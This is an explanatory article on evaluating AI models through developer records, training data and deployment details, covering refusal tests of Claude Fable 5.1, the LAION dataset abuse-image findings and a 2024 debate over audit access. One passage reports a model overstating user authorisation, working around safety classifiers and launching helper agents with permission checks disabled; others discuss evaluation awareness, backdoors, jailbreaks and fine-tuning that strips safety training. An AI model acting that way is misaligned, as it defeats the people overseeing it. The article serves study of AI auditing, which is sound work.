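# Outside-the-box evaluation of AI models: using documentation, internal findings and surrounding systems as evidence

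## What outside-the-box evaluation means

Outside-the-box evaluation assesses an AI model using information about how its developer built, tested and deployed it. This information includes descriptions of the training data, the training code, the developer's own test results and the design of the software around the finished model. Most other evaluation examines the model itself, either by grading its answers to questions or by studying its internal computations. Evaluators outside the developer use outside-the-box evaluation mainly on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Much of the information they need is confidential, so they usually depend on the developer to provide it.

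### One failed test, three explanations

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5.1. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested the model on its benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) the same day, in 10,552 runs. The model answered 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark, TxBench-PP, and refused nearly all of the biosecurity tasks.

Someone who wants to know whether this model could help make a biological weapon learns very little from that result, because it could have several causes. The model may lack the knowledge because the developer removed the relevant material before training. It may have the knowledge but have learned in later training to refuse. Or it may be able to answer, but a separate program blocks the question before it reaches the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language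 Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same options as ways to safeguard models that anyone can download. The cause matters because some safeguards are easier to undo than others. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the blocking program, and a little further training undoes most trained refusals, but restoring missing knowledge generally takes more work.

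LatchBio tried to infer the cause of the refusals from outside. Most biosecurity refusals arrived almost instantly, which suggested that a classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts requests into allowed and blocked) had stopped the question before the model began work. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came midway through the analysis. The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and runs its commands. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time under one harness and 16.8% under another. This evidence is useful, but a mid-task refusal could come from a classifier reading the output or from the model's own training, and timing alone isn't enough to tell which.

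Most of the answer is in the developer's records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, discloses that Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images on which human experts averaged 0.221, so Fable 5.1 does not lack the knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the filter, in which classifiers send flagged biology questions to a weaker model, and Fable 5.1 kept the biological safeguards of its predecessor, Fable 5. Trained refusal also played some part. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores on this group of tests, and it took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

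A successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) might have shown LatchBio that the model had the knowledge, but a hundred failed attempts would not have shown whether it did. Still, the answer from the records rests on Anthropic's account of its own model, which LatchBio could not check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a later release, with one underlying model and two sets of safeguards.

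Records are just as useful when the knowledge really is missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. They then used a technique called circuit breaking to suppress the dangerous knowledge in a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered and suppressed models did about equally badly when questioned about it. After further training on harmless Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge soon came back, while the filtered models still lacked it. An evaluator able to retrain a model could therefore find out which kind it was, but one with a reliable record of its training data would know without running the experiment.

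### Four kinds of access

In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box access" in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and used it alongside three terms from security and software testing. The paper defines an audit as a structured evaluation against stated criteria and examines how much an auditor can find out with each kind of access.

- Black-box access lets an evaluator write inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. LatchBio had this.
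- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, for example the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access is full access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune it (train it further).
- Outside-the-box access gives additional information about the system's development and deployment.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how a small change in the weights or the input would change the result, which makes them very useful for finding inputs that cause failures. Casper and colleagues also coined "de facto white-box access" for arrangements where evaluators can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights.

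### What counts as contextual information

Outside-the-box access covers a mixed bag of material. The paper names the seven kinds below; the examples come partly from the Fable case.

| Kind of information | An example |
|---|---|
| Methods | Who rated the model's answers during training, and how far those people resemble the public |
| Source code | The developer's program for fine-tuning, which an evaluator can reuse |
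| Documentation | A written account of why the developer chose one design over another |
| Hyperparameters | The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights |
| Training data | The collection of genomes behind the biology model Evo 2, which leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
| Deployment details | The rule that sends a flagged biology question from Fable 5 to a weaker model |
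| Internal findings | The virology score that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.1 |

The list is open-ended. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a longer one that includes records of computing use, incident reports and walkthroughs in which an evaluator watches a workflow from start to finish.

Casper and colleagues also count technical assistance, meaning computing resources and help from the developer's engineers. They quote Anthropic on an early audit by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic concluded that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, since AI companies have most of the skill in getting a model to perform at its limit. But letting a developer freely shape an audit would undermine the audit's independence, so Casper and colleagues suggest that developers answer specific requests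 in good faith.

### A separate axis

It is tempting to picture the four kinds of access as a ladder, with black-box at the bottom and outside-the-box at the top. Black, grey and white do form a ladder, since each includes what the one before it allows. Contextual information lies on a separate axis. Casper and colleagues show this in a table of evaluation techniques, condensed here:

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
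|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, hand-written attacks and attacks that need only queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks using gradients or activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Methodological evaluation, data evaluation, complementary tests, use of source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |

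Outside-the-box access lets an evaluator judge how the developer trained the model and fixed its flaws (a methodological evaluation), examine the training set for problems such as hateful or copyrighted material (a data evaluation), and design complementary tests to cover what the developer's own testing left out. It does not, on its own, let the evaluator query the model. Access to source code saves the evaluator weeks of rebuilding what the developer already has.

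White-box access gives none of these four, even though it is also called full access. A file of weights doesn't include a list of the texts used to train the model or a record of decisions to skip a test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) also lacks this information unless the developer has published the records as well.

In practice, outside-the-box evaluation overlaps with other kinds of evaluation. The Wikipedia experiment by O'Brien and colleagues used white-box access to get indirect evidence about training data. Evaluators need the developer's findings to design complementary tests, but they also have to query the model to run them.

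Records can also mislead without tests, because a record of what was removed from the training data doesn't show what the model failed to learn. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the researchers could confidently detect a loss in the largest model for only one virus family, the retroviruses. A reader who saw only the record of the removal would have expected the models to do worse on viruses across the board.

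### Training stages and the evidence they leave

A developer trains a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models, which are small by current standards at 6.9 billion weights each, on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then trained them on another 50 billion tokens, with a larger share of instructive and specialised text, in a phase developers call annealing or midtraining. Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some requests.

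Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers do it during post-training, and evaluators with white-box access do it to search for dormant abilities. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest filtered model for only about 80 dollars of computing. They trained it on proteins from the families they had removed from its original training data, so the fine-tuning taught the model something it had never seen. An evaluator who ran the same experiment without the training record could easily mistake the result for knowledge the model already had.

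A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot, is a version of the model saved during training. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 was a checkpoint. Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each model and considers the trend across them together with the release candidate's results. An outsider with access only to the released model cannot do this.

A transcript is the full record of one model run, including the model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. LatchBio used transcripts to find that a typical mid-task refusal came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. Evaluators who see only the answers can be misled. For example, when the earlier Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the company's coding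 tool noted the switch in a separate log entry and left the answer text unmarked.

Vals AI explained in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately let Opus 4.8 answer whenever Fable 5 refused. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second counts a refusal as wrong even if Fable 5 knew the answer.

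A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes while working toward an answer. It is often the best available clue to why a model did something, and evaluators often ask for it, but it isn't a faithful record of the model's computation. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in this reasoning, and took that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

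Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release. Anthropic monitored such use and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, an outside tester who ran ten thousand queries would expect to see at most one case, and would also need to recognise it as a problem.

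A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass any number of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's written argument about how much risk its models pose, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Records of ordinary use help because they show the model in situations that nobody set up as a test.

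### How deep the records go

Outside-the-box access can give evaluators very different amounts of information. Casper and colleagues note that a model card, a short summary of a model, is much less informative than complete records of training and testing. The training-data passage in the Fable 5.1 system card gives little detail. Anthropic says there that it cleaned and filtered the data, by "deduplication and classification" among other methods, but does not list the topics it removed. O'Brien and colleagues had already observed in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned such filtering but none gave precise details of what they had filtered or how they had checked the result. By contrast, O'Brien's team published its own filtering code, data and models, and reported that its stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. An evaluator could not have ruled out missing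 knowledge in Fable 5.1 from the training-data passage and needed the virology score to do so.

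## Documentation and dataset audits before the term existed (2018–2023)

Researchers were asking developers for such records years before Casper and colleagues coined the term "outside-the-box access" in 2024. The earliest proposals were standard forms for developers to fill in and publish. By 2020, a team of mostly Google staff had designed a full audit based on internal documents. From 2021, outsiders directly searched the training data of image models where its creators had made it public.

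### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the collections of examples that developers use to train and test models. The creator of a dataset answers seven groups of questions, which roughly follow the dataset's life. The first two cover motivation (why someone made it, and who paid) and composition, including known errors and any confidential or offensive content. The next two cover how the creator collected the data, including whether the people in it consented, and how they cleaned and labelled it. The last three cover uses, distribution and maintenance, including which tasks the dataset is unfit for and who will correct mistakes.

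Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On advice from lawyers, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead, so that nobody had to make a legal judgement to fill in the form.

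In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) designed a companion form, one or two pages long, for trained models. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Most of the new information is in the test results, which the developer breaks down by factors such as age, gender or lighting, and by combinations of them, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups. A second sample card covers a classifier for toxic comments, whose first version did poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Some users had already encountered this problem, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest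 that routine model cards might have helped the developer find it earlier.

An auditor who has only these forms can look for gaps and contradictions, and can compare a planned use with the uses the developer ruled out. With query access to the model, the auditor can also rerun the reported tests, since Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to include test sets that are open to third parties. The training data is much harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues concede in their model card template that the training data section "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the sample card for the toxicity classifier lists the training data as proprietary.

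Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and recommended outside audits alongside it. The test results in a card are also only summaries. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) later proposed linking such reports to a log of each test run, with its prompts, outputs, scores and settings, and found no earlier format that did this.

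### An audit that runs on documents

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a five-stage audit for a company's own audit team. Each stage produces documents that feed into the final report. They noted that outside auditors see only a model's outputs, usually after release, and that companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. An internal team can see all of these before launch.

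| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose and who it could harm | Product requirements, statement of the company's AI principles, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and list ways it could fail | Map of the people involved, overview of the system, review of its design history, interview records |
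| Artifact collection | Gather the records of development and note what is missing | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways listed earlier | Results of adversarial tests, chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the stated principles and decide what to do | Updated risk analysis, plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report |

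Testing comes fourth, and the earlier documents determine what to test. Raji and colleagues took this order from safety engineering, particularly failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the foreseeable ways a design can fail before they test it. The design history file comes from medicine, where device makers must record each design decision.

One of the paper's two invented cases is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In the mapping stage, the auditors realise that the booth could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling. In the collection stage, they fill in a datasheet for CelebA, the public set of celebrity photographs behind the detector, and find that only 22.1% of the faces belong to people over 46. This plausibly explains the errors on older men in Mitchell's sample card, which describes a detector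 trained on the same photographs. Output tests would reveal the errors, but auditors can use the datasheet to identify a possible cause and a remedy. They could add more varied faces and retrain the detector, though only the retraining would confirm the cause.

The other case is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The audit might lead the company to stall or cancel the project. Both clients are fictional, so the paper shows how the framework would work but not whether a real company would accept an unwelcome result. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share the company's interests and warned that these audits could turn into reputation management. They saw internal audits as one part of a wider system, partly because the documents could later help outside auditors.

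### Searching LAION-400M

Outsiders who had a model's training data didn't need to rely on the developer's account of it, but they didn't have the data for the most influential image models of the time. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on 400 million pairs of images and text. Its model card described the source as a mix of existing datasets and "crawling a handful of websites". Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had to use a reply on the code-sharing site GitHub to find out how OpenAI had put together the captions.

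LAION, a German non-profit, built an open substitute. It took images and their captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the pairs that CLIP scored as a good enough match. The first version, LAION-400M, came out in 2021 with about 414 million pairs. LAION also offered a search page where anyone could type a word and see matching images.

Birhane and colleagues first used that page, where ordinary words such as "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty" returned pornographic images, some of them depicting rape. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was unsafe for work. The search results couldn't show whether that estimate was right, because the search software also relied on CLIP and might have favoured such images. So the researchers downloaded the dataset's 32 metadata files and searched the text directly. For each word, they counted how many of the entries with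 that word in the caption also had one of seven terms, such as "porn" or "sex", in the caption or web address.

| Word in caption | Matching entries | Entries with a flagged term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% |

LAION had attached a safety label generated by CLIP to each entry. Of the 11,782 flagged "Desi" entries, 9,327 were labelled unlikely to be unsafe and only 164 were labelled unsafe. The researchers took this as a sign that the label was unreliable. They acknowledged that their own method was crude. The seven terms included "hot" and "adult", which also appear in innocent captions, and a check that matched parts of words would have caught "photo" because it contains "hot". The percentages are therefore rough, and they cover only three words, which the researchers chose because the search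 page had already returned bad results for them. Still, the metadata showed that the search software alone could not explain what they had seen.

In *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), Birhane and other colleagues compared LAION-400M with a later set of about two billion English pairs. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), they ran a model that detects hateful text over 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12 million from the larger. Hateful text was more common in the larger set, which counted against the then-popular belief that scale would make up for careless selection.

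### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION's next dataset, LAION-5B, had more than 5.8 billion entries, each a caption and a link to an image. *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced it, included a datasheet in its appendix. In the datasheet, LAION wrote that the data included sexually explicit, racist and abusive content, cited the criticism by Birhane and colleagues, and advised that "under no circumstance should any models be put into production" with the dataset as it stood. LAION also recorded that the ethics reviewers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had found no serious ethical issues. Developers later used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators from Stability AI, a company that had co-sponsored the dataset.

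In September 2023 another researcher tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that a public dataset might contain child sexual abuse material. The researcher had become suspicious after reading keywords in the image descriptions (Fortune, 2023). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the four techniques Thiel used to search the dataset. The main one was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that turns an image into a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes to find exact copies of known files. These two methods can only find images that child protection organisations already have on record. To find new ones, Thiel used classifiers and a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for images that closely resemble the known ones. Outside parties then checked the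 candidates.

The search began with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). It covered about half a percent of the dataset, more than 32 million entries according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside parties confirmed 1,008. The Stanford researchers did not look at the images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they reported the links to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and that the Canadian organisation confirmed matches where it could.

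Thiel called the result a "significant undercount". According to IT World Canada, this was partly because the lists of known images are incomplete, many links had died since LAION collected them, and the researchers did not have LAION's original images.

On December 19, 2023, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking down its datasets, including LAION-5B and LAION-400M. It couldn't recall copies already downloaded. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It had compared LAION-5B with more than 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links from two child protection organisations, along with a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. LAION didn't need to open any links to do this because it had kept fingerprints of its images since early 2023 to guard against tampering.

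LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of those links were probably dead. The bound covers only images that its partners knew about by July 2024, so it doesn't conflict with Thiel's view that the true number was higher. LAION also complained that it heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist a day before publication. It said Stanford had known for weeks or months, and that earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner.

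### Why output tests would not have found them

By 2023 researchers knew that image generators could produce sexual images of children. Thiel wanted to know whether the training data included real abuse images. The models' outputs could not show this because different kinds of training can lead to the same output. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child safety non-profit Thorn says Stable Diffusion 1.5 is particularly high risk because its training data contained abuse material and because its developers trained it on explicit images of adults together with harmless images of children, which the model can combine. Offenders have also trained copies of the model further on their own abuse images.

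A clean result would have been just as hard to interpret. The 1,008 confirmed images amount to roughly one entry in 5.8 million, and a model may never reproduce something so rare, however many prompts a tester tries. In many countries, a tester who did generate such an image would be committing a crime. An output test also would not have produced the web addresses that child protection organisations needed to get the images taken down.

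Even with access to the dataset, casual inspection would probably have missed them. At that rate, someone who checked a million random entries would have had about an 84% chance of seeing none of the confirmed images. Thiel's search worked because it checked the data against lists of known images that the dataset's creators had not used. It did not measure how much the images had affected any model, which would require tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

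### Scoring what companies disclose

LAION's critics could search its data because LAION had published it, and most leading developers publish far less. In October 2023 a group led by Stanford researchers launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much these developers disclose. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model that others build on.

The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the first edition, 32 covered the resources behind a model (data, labour, computing), 33 covered the model itself and 35 its distribution and use. One indicator in the first two editions, quoted in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, was whether the developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labour. The team writes down in advance what would count as adequate disclosure for each indicator, gathers information about a company's main model, scores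 it and lets the company respond. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies wrote for the Index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the Index team |

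The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but both changes partly reflect changes in how the index was compiled. Much of the 2024 rise came from the new procedure, which let companies disclose previously unpublished information in their reports. They did so on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter and added four companies, all of which scored poorly. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

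Stronger evidence suggests that companies actually became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. Some companies became more open, and IBM's score of 95 is the highest in any edition.

Training data has been among the weakest areas in every edition of the Index. In 2025 no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders could not tell how much of a good score came from memorised answers. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. The Index scores how much companies disclose, so an auditor would still have to check the answers of a company with a high score. Some jurisdictions, including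 the European Union and California, have since passed laws on what developers must document.

### The 2023 pilots on GPT-4 and Claude

A few outsiders got access that the public did not have. ARC Evals, then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and now the independent organisation METR, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. Many people came to call this work auditing, but METR rejected that description in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, saying the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight.

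METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model.

ARC also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that ARC had tested several early versions but could not fine-tune them and had not tested the released version. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions in ARC's tests. A reassuring result on an early version was therefore weak evidence about the released one. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge whether the model had dangerous abilities.

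METR said that outside evaluators needed formal arrangements with commitments on access, and that it did not yet have any.

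## The 2024 argument over which access an audit needs

The 2023 pilots did not settle how much access an outside evaluator needs, and two papers published in 2024 differed on the question. In January, Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires access to a model's internals and development records as well as the ability to query it. In October, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that every meaningful audit needs at least query access to the finished model, and that any further access should depend on the audit's purpose.

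They agree on a good deal. Cen and Alur accept that queries are often not enough, and Casper and colleagues never suggest that records could replace tests. They disagree mostly about the default level of access. Casper and colleagues worried that the voluntary black-box audits of the time would become the norm, and that a weak audit could do harm by giving the public false confidence. The first worry was reasonable, since most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user in December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

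### What an auditor gains from the records

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have contextual information because it helps them design and run tests, offers clues to possible problems, and helps them trace a problem to its source.

The argument for giving auditors source code is mainly about efficiency. An auditor may want to fine-tune a model to see whether harmful abilities come back. This takes carefully configured code and hyperparameters, which developers often settle on only after weeks or months of testing. An auditor who starts from scratch loses time and may get the procedure wrong. Badly configured fine-tuning can make an unsafe model look safe, because the dangerous ability doesn't appear. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the auditor has used the developer's code.

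Details of the developer's methods can reveal shortcuts. The paper's example is a model trained on the judgements of people who don't represent the wider population, which suggests particular social biases to look for. If nearly all of those people came from one country, an auditor could write prompts about matters on which that country's views are unusual. Without these details, the auditor would have to guess which of many possible biases to test. The developer's internal findings also help by showing what the company has already tested.

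A developer's methods also matter when it says it has fixed a flaw. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the examples used for the fix and the model's weights from before and after it. If the examples are all phrased alike, the auditor can try other phrasings, since the fix may work only for the phrasing in the examples.

The paper's main example for data is the work of Birhane and Thiel, who found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in the LAION datasets. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may need the training data to judge whether a developer's use of copyrighted work was lawful. The data also helps them investigate poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model to misbehave. That risk is greatest for models trained on text from the open internet, where anyone can publish.

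Training data also helps auditors interpret test scores. A model may have memorised test questions that were in its training data, which researchers call test contamination, and an auditor with access to the data can search for those questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* still listed contamination among the problems with benchmark-based assessments two years later.

The fourth argument is about the developer's accountability. Documentation can show why a developer chose one design over another, and internal test reports can show how the developer responded to bad results. A model with a serious flaw looks the same from the outside whether the company missed the flaw or knew about it for months and released the model anyway, but a regulator deciding on a penalty would treat those two cases very differently.

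Casper and colleagues also expect that developers who have to document their decisions for an auditor will take fewer risks. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it. In the appendix, they warn that under the same requirement companies may disclose selectively, shop around for a lenient auditor, or produce paperwork that makes them look more cooperative than they are.

### What only the model's internals can show

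Records contain what somebody at the company knew or thought worth writing down. Some flaws are unknown to everyone there, and an auditor has to examine the model itself to find them.

One example is a backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to include the trigger, and the training data reveals it only if the poisoned examples stand out. With white-box access, an auditor can search for a change to the model's activations that produces the bad behaviour, without having to find the trigger. Casper and colleagues call this a latent space attack. They argue that it makes some failures easier to find because a model's activations represent concepts more abstractly than its input does. They also describe the method as an active area of research, and the evidence they cite that it predicts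 resistance to ordinary attacks comes from vision models.

A developer may truthfully document that it trained a model to refuse requests for malware. The model may still have a dormant ability to write malware, and the documentation doesn't show how easily someone could undo the training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can measure directly how easily this happens. The result matters most for models whose weights are public or might leak, and for those that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service.

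Gradients can also lead an auditor to prompts that make the model fail but look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. For several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers first developed the prompts on open-weight models and then used them on the closed ones. Black-box testers can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box work, though the attacks don't always transfer.

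Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views, to illustrate what access to a model's internals could add. A black-box tester could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but would learn only about the questions asked. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than the black-box comparison, although a better classifier might have succeeded, and the paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect.

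The more ambitious hope is to understand a model's computations well enough to predict its behaviour across whole classes of inputs. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model never fails. A full account of the model's mechanism might, but Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a detailed account was not yet possible for leading models. Internal evidence also has to be reported accurately. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from access, and tests whether audit reports rely on internal evidence from a different case.

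### The case for querying the finished model

Cen and Alur start from the fact that two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because these also depend on the architecture, the learning algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. Neither the training procedure nor the model's "skeleton" (their term for its architecture and the way its components connect, without the trained weights) determines these properties on its own. An auditor who has read every document about a hiring model may still need query access, so that they can submit applications and see how the model scores a particular group of applicants.

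They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which gives evidence about the specific car that people will drive. An auditor with the model's weights could also inspect every component. Documentation, by contrast, is someone's description of the model or of the process that produced it.

Auditors can also choose their own inputs, so they can test a system before release and try extreme situations, whereas logs cover only what has already happened. The same tests work on any model with the same kinds of input and output, so an auditor can reuse them on several companies' products and after a redesign. This makes audits cheaper to repeat, which matters to a regulator with few technical staff. Queries reveal little about trade secrets or personal data, so companies have less reason to object. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property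 behind a commercial model.

Finally, Cen and Alur think AI is unusually well suited to this sort of test. To test a company's human recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather them all and ask them to judge sample applications, and the recruiters could hide their preferences. The auditor can repeat the test on an AI system as often as necessary, and they say the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

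That guarantee holds only if the tested system is the one people use and behaves the same way under test. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how the first condition fails through "configuration drift". The model's weights stay the same, but the developer enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to a different model, and the old results no longer apply. The second condition fails if the model recognises tests. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A standard test for the whole industry would be especially easy to prepare for. Cen and Alur list such manipulation among the problems future work needs to solve.

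Cen and Alur also acknowledge that a black-box audit reveals nothing about the developer's intentions, which American law often takes into account, or about whether the developer followed good practice. In their example, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook users' feeds around 2017 gave reactions, such as the angry emoji, five times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the formula or drop it. Casper and colleagues make much the same argument about accountability.

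Cen and Alur propose deciding how much access an audit needs by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor states the requirement, decides how much risk of error is tolerable, and works out what evidence would show whether the requirement is met. They apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The law concerns outcomes, such as the rates at which a tool selects men and women. An auditor who knows the makeup of the applicant pool can estimate those rates by querying the tool, and it isn't clear that stronger access would add anything. An audit of whether a model has "unlearned" someone's personal data may require more knowledge of the model.

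A company gains nothing by handing over information if the auditor presumes that its system complies until the evidence shows otherwise. Presuming non-compliance instead means the company has to supply enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. *Access Denied* (2025) similarly favours making audited companies justify any restriction on access, and would not accept commercial interest alone as a justification. It favours dealing with privacy when auditors publish their results.

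### Google's claim about source code

Companies had taken a side before either paper appeared. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that "there will always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote the claim and call it unsubstantiated.

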